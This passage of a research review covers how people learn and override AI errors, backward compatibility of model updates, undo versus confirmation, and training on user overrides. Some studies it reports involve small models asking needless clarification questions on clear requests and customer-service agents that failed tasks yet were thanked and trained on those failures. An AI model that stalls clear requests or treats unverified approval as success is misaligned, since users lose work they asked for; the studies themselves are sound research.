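*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes two related findings. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people can use a person's performance on one task to predict that person's performance on another, but are poor at doing the same for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models too. That expectation would mislead a user who sees a chatbot solve a hard problem and then trusts it with an easy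 one that it gets wrong.

### Knowing how often a system fails, but not where

Users need to know a system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong, to tell which predictions to override. The Stall Catchers study tested whether people could learn a very simple boundary. The AI made ten errors in each set of 40 videos. In one version, nine of the errors were stalled vessels labeled as flowing, and in another, nine were flowing vessels labeled as stalled. In a third, the errors were split evenly between the two types.

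After 80 videos with the AI, half of them with feedback, 72% of volunteers said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of error it made. Most (62%) thought it made both types equally often, whichever version they had used. Of the 33 people who answered this question after using a version that made one type more often, only 9 identified the more common type. These volunteers were familiar with the task, and there were only two types of error to tell apart.

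The volunteers still benefited from the AI, and their average accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. They seem to have caught its errors by judging the videos themselves, not by knowing which errors it tended to make. They were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, and they rejected 17 out of every 25 wrong recommendations when most errors were false reports of stalls, compared with 12 when most were missed stalls. People who don't understand a system can still override errors they can see, but this doesn't help them where their own judgement is weak.

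Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people rely on a system differently when it fails on easy tasks rather than hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to write instructions for the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

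Average bids fell by only 6 cents, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, its value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. They may have doubted their ability to write good instructions. But if they expected their instructions to work 60% of the time, which would explain the 27-cent bid, bids should still have fallen by 12 cents. The demonstration had only ten examples, however, so people had some reason to keep relying on what they already believed about AI tools.

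Bids were similar after errors on easy tasks (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to be more damaging, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. Those errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so people may have noticed that the tasks were easy without changing what they were willing to pay.

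The comparison uses each group's average bid, so it doesn't show whether people learned where the tool failed. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, and still have the same average as someone who had noticed no pattern.

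## Making a system's errors easier to predict

Users who know which kinds of input a system gets wrong can override it well without judging every case from scratch. In the 2019 paper *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name on confidence scores), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how easily people learn this. They argue that people override better when a system's errors follow a simple, consistent rule, and that a slightly less accurate model can be worth having if its errors follow such a rule.

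### Simple and consistent errors

An error boundary is simple if a few features are enough to describe it. For example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who knew this could think hard about those patients and accept the model's predictions for the rest.

Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which a simulated assistant, Marvin, labelled coloured shapes as defective or not. The true labels were random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button to get the right answer, but this earned nothing. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

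In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to override small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes before about round 45 and eventually realised that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned more when the system's errors fitted one combination of features, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Workers also tended to earn less when the shapes had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

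Randomness mattered most when Marvin made errors both on shapes that fitted the rule and on shapes that didn't. In three versions, Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the shapes that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% as they played. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the shapes that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

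The payments may explain part of this difference. Accepting a label outside the rule earned 4 cents in the first three versions, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average in the fourth. Workers in the fourth version therefore had less to gain from learning the rule. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out careless ones. This probably removed some who tried to learn the rule and failed.

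Real errors are usually harder to learn than Marvin's. In the Stall Catchers study, most volunteers did not notice when nine out of ten errors were of the same type. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### How a better model can make people less accurate

When a developer updates a system, what users have learned about it can become wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate model and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts those mistakes.

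They define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new one is right on 85, but these include only 70 of the 80 that the old model got right, so compatibility is 70/80 = 87.5%. A user has learned exactly which 20 cases the old model gets wrong, decides those 20 without the model's help, and gets 75% of them right.

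| Per 100 cases | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Accepted predictions that are right | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| User's own answers that are right | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 11.25 of 15 |
| Total right | 95 | 85 | 96.25 |

The update lowers the user's accuracy by ten points, although the model has improved by five. If the old model's accuracy is $a$ and the user is right on a share $p$ of the cases they decide alone, accuracy with old habits is

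$$aC + (1-a)\,p .$$

The new model's accuracy doesn't appear in this formula because the user ignores it on the cases where the model has improved. Only the model's new errors affect the result. An update that kept all 80 right answers and corrected one error would be only 81% accurate, but the user would still get 95 cases right.

Relearning can also take a long time to pay off. The user loses 10 right answers per 100 cases until they adapt, and then gains only 1.25 per 100 compared with the old model. If they adapt after 100 cases, they need another 800 cases to make up the loss. The harm would be smaller for someone who still checked some of the predictions they had learned to trust.

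Bansal and colleagues tested this with Marvin by raising its accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors. For example, it might have been wrong about all blue squares before the update and only about small blue squares afterwards. These workers earned more than workers who had no update. Others got an equally accurate update that made new kinds of error, and they earned less than workers who had no update.

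The large penalty made new errors especially harmful. Even a worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could gain only 20 cents per 100 shapes from the update, by accepting five more right labels. Accepting one new error cancelled this gain, because the worker lost 16 cents instead of earning 4. With a smaller penalty, an incompatible update might have increased workers' earnings sooner.

### Penalising new errors

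Standard training takes no account of which cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a penalty for errors on those cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the new model gives to the right answer, so that its usual loss on a case is $L = -\log q$. The new loss is

$$L_c = \begin{cases} (1+\lambda)\,L & \text{if the old model was right} \\ L & \text{if it was wrong,}\end{cases}$$

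where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 2 and the new model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51 on a case the old model got wrong and 1.53 on a case it got right.

The researchers simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk by training one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Without the penalty, the replacements performed better but had compatibility scores of only 40% to 76%. A mild penalty raised compatibility with little loss of performance, but raising compatibility further made the new model noticeably worse.

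The low scores may not measure compatibility as the paper defines it. Under that definition, a score of 40% would mean the new model, though more accurate overall, failed on 60% of the cases the old one got right. The paper states that the score is zero if all of the new model's errors are new, but this does not follow from the formula. In the example above, the formula gives 87.5% even though 10 of the 15 errors are new. The reported scores might instead be the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made, which would be 33% in the example.

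Later methods reduce new errors in other ways. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes some that set a limit on new errors during training, and others that keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work by Schumann and colleagues (2024), who blended the weights of the old and new models to keep most of the improvement while introducing fewer new errors.

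### Training for joint performance

A developer could also train a model for the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who either accepts a prediction or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the case alone costs an extra $k$ in effort. If the person is right with probability $a$ when working alone, they should accept a prediction when the model's confidence is at least

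$$c = a - \frac{k}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who is always right, with $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 75%. The model's accuracy on predictions below that threshold doesn't matter, because the person ignores them.

| Per 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when confidence is above the threshold | 57 of 60 | 72 of 75 |
| Right when confidence is below it | 29 of 40 | 13 of 25 |
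| Model's own accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Joint payoff | 57 − 3 + 20 = 74 | 72 − 3 + 12.5 = 81.5 |

Model B is slightly less accurate, but it leaves the person with 15 fewer cases to solve.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise this payoff on six datasets, four of them real, using two types of model for each. Compared with standard training, the expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons and the model's accuracy fell in 11. But the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell in 9, including all 8 that used real data.

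The two payoffs differ because the expected payoff rises with the model's confidence in the right answer. If that confidence goes from 80% to 95%, the expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the person accepts the same answer and earns 1 either way. On one credit dataset, the new model learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person would have had to solve them all alone. This raised the expected payoff from 0.487 to 0.500 but lowered the actual payoff from 0.575 to 0.500.

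The case for training models for joint performance still seems sound, but this method didn't achieve it on real data. The results also come from simulations of a person who follows the threshold exactly, not from experiments with people.

### Changes between versions of a language model

Updates to language models also introduce new errors. Researchers call a right answer that becomes wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, though some studies calculate it out of only the cases the old model got right, which makes the rate $1 - C$.

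*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The old models solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems. In each of the five updates tested, the new model failed on 10 to 17 problems that the old model had solved, which was at least 8% of them.

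These losses were hard to predict even with access to the models' internal probabilities. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No measure worked best for every update. The losses also weren't limited to the questions that were hardest for the old model. The researchers suggest sending risky questions back to the old model, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't compute these measures or switch back to the old version.

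The same update can also improve a model's results with one prompt and worsen them with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested models that graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query. One prompt asked for the grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was calculated from those ratings. The table shows how often the grades matched human grades on one of the two datasets.

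| Update | Direct prompt | List of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |

With the direct prompt, the update to GPT-5 mini produced only 64% as many right grades as the old model, so at least 36% of the grades the old model got right must have become wrong. The Gemini update improved accuracy, but 5.7% of the grades that the old version got right became wrong. Some of these changes may be random variation. Yu and colleagues repeated the grading with related Gemini models and found that overall accuracy was stable, but they don't report whether individual grades were.

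### Telling users where a system fails

Developers can test a system and tell users what they find, so users don't have to discover its errors by trial and feedback. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The study recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, some people had no AI, some saw a simulated AI's predictions, and some saw both the predictions and the statements.

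Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another. The descriptions appeared only on the ten difficult items.

| Task | Descriptions compared with no AI | Descriptions compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | about 14 points more accurate | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
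| Birds | about 8 points more accurate | No significant difference |

People who saw the descriptions with the AI's predictions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the predictions. With about 25 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The descriptions did help with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's predictions identified these birds less accurately than people without AI, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate alone, so they had little to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

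The fake reviews show that people may not act on a warning even when it tells them enough to do so. There were only two possible answers, so someone told that the AI was 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks could have reversed its answer. Doing this for both difficult groups and accepting every other prediction would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. But the descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews in those two groups, and people's overall accuracy stayed below the AI's 73%.

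Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions also made people more willing to rely on the AI where it performed well. But the descriptions didn't change how people rated their trust in it, and the clearest evidence of greater reliance comes from comparisons with people who had no AI.

### Teaching rules before use

Onboarding teaches people about a system before they use it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated this by finding groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, using examples from inside and outside it. For instance, after comparing highways at night with busy city streets, it added to its description that the highways were uncongested.

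In each lesson, a person tried an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description, advice on whether to use the AI for such cases, and more examples. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each group looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

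| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advice shown during the task instead | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, and people answered faster. People who took a simpler course, with practice examples and feedback but no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two courses could be due to chance, so the descriptions may have added little to the practice.

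The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people, so there were fewer cases where they should have overridden it. GPT-3.5 also sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer, so people could tell when to be careful without the lessons.

An earlier version of the course used only examples and asked people to describe the pattern themselves. Mozannar and colleagues report that only half did so accurately. Those who did were significantly more accurate at the task, though they may have been better at it anyway. These results are a good reason to state the rule instead of expecting people to infer it.

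Users who understand how a system works may still not know where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read an explanation of how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The results were more encouraging in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), where people who had an accurate picture of their two AI advisers made better decisions over time and could better judge which was more competent when the two disagreed.

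### Whether language models can have simple error rules

A rule can help users predict a system's errors only if the errors follow a pattern. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, tried to explain an agent that had learned to play the video game Amidar about as well as a person. When they marked part of the board as already visited, which made the game no harder, the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so there was no general rule to teach users. In a later study with StarCraft 2, explanations did help players learn when to use an agent.

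Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that language models have a similar problem because they perform superhumanly on some tasks and fail unpredictably on others. Evidence from updates partly supports this. No single measure could predict which answers would flip, and a change that improved grading with one prompt made it worse with another. A rule about a chatbot's errors may therefore hold for only one version and one way of prompting it.

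Models' errors do follow some broad patterns. Mozannar and colleagues picked five subjects on which GPT-3.5 was significantly better than its average and five on which it was significantly worse. But a broad pattern often isn't strong enough to justify overriding the model. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and half of its 10 errors fall in a recognizable group of 20 questions. The model is still right on 15 of those 20, or 75%. Someone who would get 70% of them right alone, and can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, should accept all 20 answers.

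The rule is more useful for deciding what to check. One in four of the answers it picks out is wrong, compared with one in 16 of the others. A user with time to check 20 answers could find five errors by choosing from those the rule picks out, instead of the two expected from checking at random. This would work best in a product that uses a language model for one narrow task with a fixed prompt, because the developer could measure the error rate for each type of request. The developer would have to repeat the measurements after every update. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions each time the model changes, but they didn't test whether this helps people drop their old habits.

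## Controls for rejecting and undoing, and what the system learns from them

The control for rejecting a wrong prediction affects how much time the user loses to the error. It also affects what the system can learn from the error, since many systems, including Cursor, train on users' responses.

| Control | Cost when the prediction is right | What the system records when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
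| Ignoring a suggestion | Time to read it | No response, which could have many causes |
| Choosing from a list | Time to read several options | Which of the options the user preferred |
| Editing | Time to read it | What the user changed, and to what |
| Confirming before an action | An extra step every time | A refusal, before any harm |
| Undoing after an action | None | A reversal, if the user notices the error |

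### When undo beats confirmation

Confirmation takes time on every action, while undo takes time only after an error. But people can't undo an error they don't notice.

Suppose an action is wrong with probability $e$. Asking first takes $k$ of the user's effort, and the user then catches a share $d$ of wrong actions. If a wrong action goes ahead, the user notices it in time with probability $n$ and repairs it with effort $R$. Otherwise it does harm $H$. The average loss from a wrong action that goes ahead is therefore $L = nR + (1-n)H$.

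Acting first costs $eL$ on average, and asking first costs $k + e(1-d)L$. Acting first is better if

$$e\,d\,[\,nR + (1-n)H\,] < k .$$

For autocorrect, suppose 5% of changes are wrong, a confirmation takes 1 second and the user catches 90% of errors when asked. Without a confirmation, the user notices 90% of errors and takes 3 seconds to fix each one. An unnoticed error wastes 20 seconds, perhaps because the reader has to ask what the message meant. A wrong change then wastes an average of $L$ = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 seconds. A confirmation saves only about 0.05 × 0.9 × 4.7 = 0.2 seconds per change, less than the 1 second it takes. Asking would be worthwhile only if at least 24% of changes were wrong, or if an unnoticed error wasted more than about three minutes, as a wrong dose in a prescription might.

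Users can't repair the damage from an irreversible action, so $L$ equals $H$. Suppose a system deletes old folders permanently, 1% of its choices are wrong, and each wrong deletion destroys two hours of work. A confirmation that catches half of the errors saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 36 seconds per deletion. The system should ask, because the confirmation takes only 5 seconds.

The answer changes if the system keeps deleted folders for 30 days. Suppose users notice 95% of wrong deletions in that time and need 30 seconds to restore a folder.

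| Average cost per action | Act first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect | 0.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Permanent deletion | 72 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Deletion with 30 days to undo | 3.9 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

Making the deletion reversible reduces loss far more than asking the user about it first. Most of the remaining loss comes from errors that nobody notices within 30 days, so keeping deleted folders for longer would help more than restoring them faster.

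Confirmations also become less useful if people approve them out of habit. If users caught only 5% of wrong permanent deletions when asked, the confirmation would save less time than the 5 seconds it takes. By the formula, the system should then act first, but each deletion would still lose the user 72 seconds on average. A system that can estimate the chance of error for each action can ask only when that chance is above $k/(dL)$. It would then ask less often, which might keep people's attention. With the original figures, this threshold is 0.14% for permanent deletion and 2.6% for deletion with undo.

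### Letting people adjust a forecast

Editing gives people some control over a prediction without requiring them to replace it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this makes people more willing to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect. Participants predicted high school students' ranks, from 0 to 100, on a maths test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average or rely on their own forecasts.

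In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. The second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
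|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion. The effect of control isn't specific to algorithms, though. In another study by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust forecasts by 5 points raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

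People with an adjustable model made more accurate forecasts on average, but not because their adjustments were good. In the first round of the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. Unchanged forecasts were significantly more accurate than freely adjusted ones and slightly more accurate than those with limited adjustments, though the second difference could be due to chance.

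In the second round, people chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. The average error was 17.9 points with limited adjustments, 18.2 with the unchanged model, 20.3 with free adjustments and 24.5 for people who ignored the model. The difference between the first two could again be due to chance.

The gain therefore came from more people using the model. If people who use the model are off by 18 points and everyone else by 24.5, raising the share who use it from 47% to 70% lowers the average error from 21.4 to 20.0 points, even if no adjustment improves a forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often made the model's forecasts worse, and that larger adjustments might help when people have information the model lacks. A tight limit on adjustments prevents those useful corrections as well as the harmful ones.

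If people adjust a forecast partly to feel in control, a system that treated each adjustment as a correction would learn to make changes that don't improve accuracy.

### X2T: learning from backspaces

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) is an early system that learns from overrides, in a setting where overrides are unusually reliable. It helps people who can't use a keyboard to type with other signals, such as eye gaze. Users must calibrate an ordinary gaze interface by looking at known targets, and it can become less accurate when they move or the light changes. X2T keeps learning during normal use by treating each backspace as a sign that it typed the wrong word.

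In the main experiment, eight words appeared on buttons around a screen. X2T then repeated these steps:

1. The user looks at a word, and a webcam records images of their eyes, $x$.
2. The default interface estimates the probability $\bar\pi(u\mid x)$ that the user wants each word $u$.
3. A second model estimates the probability $p_\theta(r=1\mid x,u)$ that the user would *not* backspace that word.
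4. X2T multiplies the two estimates and types the word with the highest result.
5. If the user backspaces, X2T records $r=0$. Otherwise it records $r=1$.
6. X2T adds this example to its data and slightly adjusts the second model to predict backspaces better.

The combined probability is

$$\pi(u\mid x) \propto p_\theta(r=1\mid x,u)\;\bar\pi(u\mid x).$$

Suppose the default interface gives "ship" 50%, "sheep" 30% and "shop" 20%. The user has often backspaced "ship" after similar eye images, so the second model gives the three words a 20%, 70% and 10% chance of not being backspaced. Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02. Dividing each product by their sum gives 30%, 64% and 6%, so X2T types "sheep".

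Twelve people used the default interface for 250 selections to provide initial data. They then made 250 selections with X2T and another 250 with the default interface, with half the people using X2T first and half using the default interface first. Each selection took about 4 seconds. X2T was more accurate for 10 of the 12 people and helped most where the default interface did badly.

The two systems began at about the same accuracy, and the gap grew mainly because the default interface got worse while X2T did not. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that X2T can keep up with changing conditions than that it becomes steadily more accurate. Participants also adapted to X2T. When Gao and colleagues trained and tested it on eye images from people using the default interface, it did worse than it had in live use.

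They also tested X2T on recorded handwriting from 60 people, and it again beat the default interface. In a test with one person who had a brain implant, X2T chose the right one of four buttons 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the default interface. That comparison favours X2T because the default interface had to interpret signals the person had produced while using X2T. The researchers also generated the backspaces automatically.

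Backspaces worked well as labels because users saw each word immediately and knew which word they wanted. They deleted wrong words and kept right ones in 98.6% of selections. When the researchers deliberately reversed some labels, X2T still beat the default interface over a wide range of error rates and did worse only when half the labels were wrong.

### Learning from edits and interventions

Editing a word tells the system what the user wanted, as well as that the word was wrong, which is all a backspace shows. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised flawed answers using artificial feedback of varying detail. Compared with no feedback, they fixed 3% to 10% more cases when told only that a problem existed, 6% to 17% more when told what it was, and 9% to 32% more when told how to fix it.

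*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a writing assistant on a user's edits. The assistant can learn to produce the edited text, to prefer the edited text to its original draft, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. The first works badly if users stop editing once a draft is good enough, because the assistant then learns to produce half-corrected text. The second requires only that the edit improved the draft. Misra and colleagues trained versions with different methods, then decided which to keep using by how much editing their drafts needed. This did better than relying on one method, but they tested it only on simulated users.

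Intervening in an AI agent's work, by pausing it or performing a step for it, is the equivalent of an edit. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people, each completing 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. People intervened to correct errors, but also because the agent could not handle part of a page or because they had not stated a preference. For example, some specified a brand of toothpaste only after seeing the agent choose another. An intervention therefore doesn't always mean that the agent misread its instructions.

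Guo and colleagues trained models to predict at which steps people would intervene. The best was right on 85.3% of steps. A model that never predicts an intervention would be right just as often, because people intervened on only about 15% of steps. The best model's score for finding interventions was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training.

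They then built an agent that asks for help when a model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent. But nobody was randomly assigned to an agent, and 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier one, so the improvement is uncertain.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used interventions to find the internal cause of a failure in small language models, which asked for clarification when a request was already clear. If a user asks to send the draft addressed to Sam and only one such draft exists, the model wastes the user's time by asking which one to send. Despite the paper's title, the labels came from a rule with access to the right answer rather than from people, though they closely matched the judgments of two human annotators.

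The researchers looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separated needless questions from direct actions. During use, if the activity indicated that the request was clear but the model was about to ask a question, they shifted the activity towards the pattern for acting. In three runs of 200 tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, failures fell from 86–95 per run to 16–24. But the shift also made the model act slightly more often on ambiguous requests, where it should have asked. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made it fail slightly more often in the episodes the simulated supervisor watched.

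Training on the corrections carried a similar risk, because a correction shows what the agent should have done in one case but not how widely that applies. Training Qwen's whole network removed most of its needless questions, but also 11 to 14 of every 100 legitimate ones. The same method met the researchers' targets in 9 of 10 runs across four other model families. For one of those families, gemma, training only the layers that seemed responsible produced a model that never asked anything.

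### What overrides fail to record

**Errors the user accepted** look like successes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that worked as customer service agents for 30 simulated days and trained each night on conversations from that day. A separate model chose the conversations by reading the customers' final reactions, but the simulated customers could not see the database that recorded whether an agent had completed their request. In 80% of the chosen conversations, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

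The larger agent, trained on customers' reactions, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Agents trained only on verified successes also declined, to 13%, but with three runs each, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline requests, which both groups had practised. Agents trained on verified successes completed 35% of those, and agents trained on customers' reactions completed 2%.

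Accepted predictions can also become data for the next model, as when a programmer keeps a suggested piece of code that is later used for training. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models this by adding some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the current model in each round of training. The extra data made classifiers more accurate but more biased.

Users can't respond to predictions they never see. If a filter hides code suggestions that it expects programmers to reject, it gets no evidence when that expectation is wrong. The model that generates the suggestions could improve a great deal on one type of code while the filter kept hiding its suggestions for that code.

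**Silence or distraction** can look like rejection. A programmer may ignore a good suggestion because a colleague has just asked a question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study a related problem with chatbots, where a user may like an answer but have no reason to copy it. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act.

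Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its casual replies. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the casual replies they like, and they never copy responses they dislike. The copy rates are then 48% and 4%, so a system that treated copying as approval would rate factual answers twelve times as highly as casual replies, even though users liked 79% of the casual replies they didn't copy.

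Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating both how likely users are to like an answer and how likely they are to act. They prove that the correction removes the bias if these estimates are right, and it worked in tests with simulated feedback. But the records contain only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 4% of replies, they could like 80% of replies and copy 5% of those, or like 5% and copy 80% of those. Separating the two probabilities requires further assumptions or other data, such as ratings from a sample of users.

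**Corrections can themselves be wrong**, and this becomes more likely as the system improves. The user in the earlier example overrides a 95% accurate system about 7 times in 100 predictions, and about 5 of those overrides reject a right prediction. If the system took every override to mean that its prediction was wrong, about 70% of those labels would be wrong. Of the 93 predictions the user accepted, only about 3 would be wrong. This user's overrides are much less reliable as labels than their acceptances.

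### Repairing the data with random display and outcome checks

A system can learn about the predictions it would normally hide by showing a small random share of them. If it shows 1 in 20, each response represents 20 of these predictions. In the earlier Copilot example, showing a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance wastes 2.5 seconds on average. Measuring that acceptance rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 860 suggestions, or 36 minutes of programmers' time. Few programmers would notice the lost time if it were spread over hundreds of them.

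In a hospital, if advice lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on a certain kind of case, showing it on 1,000 randomly chosen cases of that kind would cause about 15 extra wrong decisions. A safer method is to record the prediction without showing it and compare it with the eventual diagnosis. This reveals whether the prediction was right, but not how a doctor would have responded to it.

Random display can't reveal errors that users accept. Finding those requires outcome checks, such as running more tests on accepted code or asking a second radiologist to read some of the scans. In the example with the 95% accurate system, about one in 31 accepted predictions is wrong. If a check takes 5 minutes, finding one of these errors takes more than two and a half hours on average.

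Checking overrides corrects more labels for the same effort than checking acceptances, because about 5 of every 7 checks would find a correct prediction that the user had rejected. But a system that checked only overrides would never find the errors its users accept. A designer could check most overrides and a small random share of acceptances, then weight the results by how often each was checked. Asking users for a reason after a few overrides, such as "wrong" or "not now", would also help separate errors from bad timing, but it would interrupt them again.

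Some outcomes become known without anyone checking. Kongsilp suggests learning from what customers do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because people may thank an agent out of politeness but are unlikely to keep the wrong item just to be polite. But a return may take weeks, and by then the system could have trained many times on an error recorded as a success.

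## Overriding predictions in hospitals, child welfare and courts

In most of the laboratory experiments, including those with nurses and teachers, a wrong decision harmed nobody. Doctors, child-welfare workers and judges are accountable for real decisions, and they often have information that the software lacks. Field studies show that they frequently override predictions, but that the quality of their overrides varies widely.

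### Medication warnings

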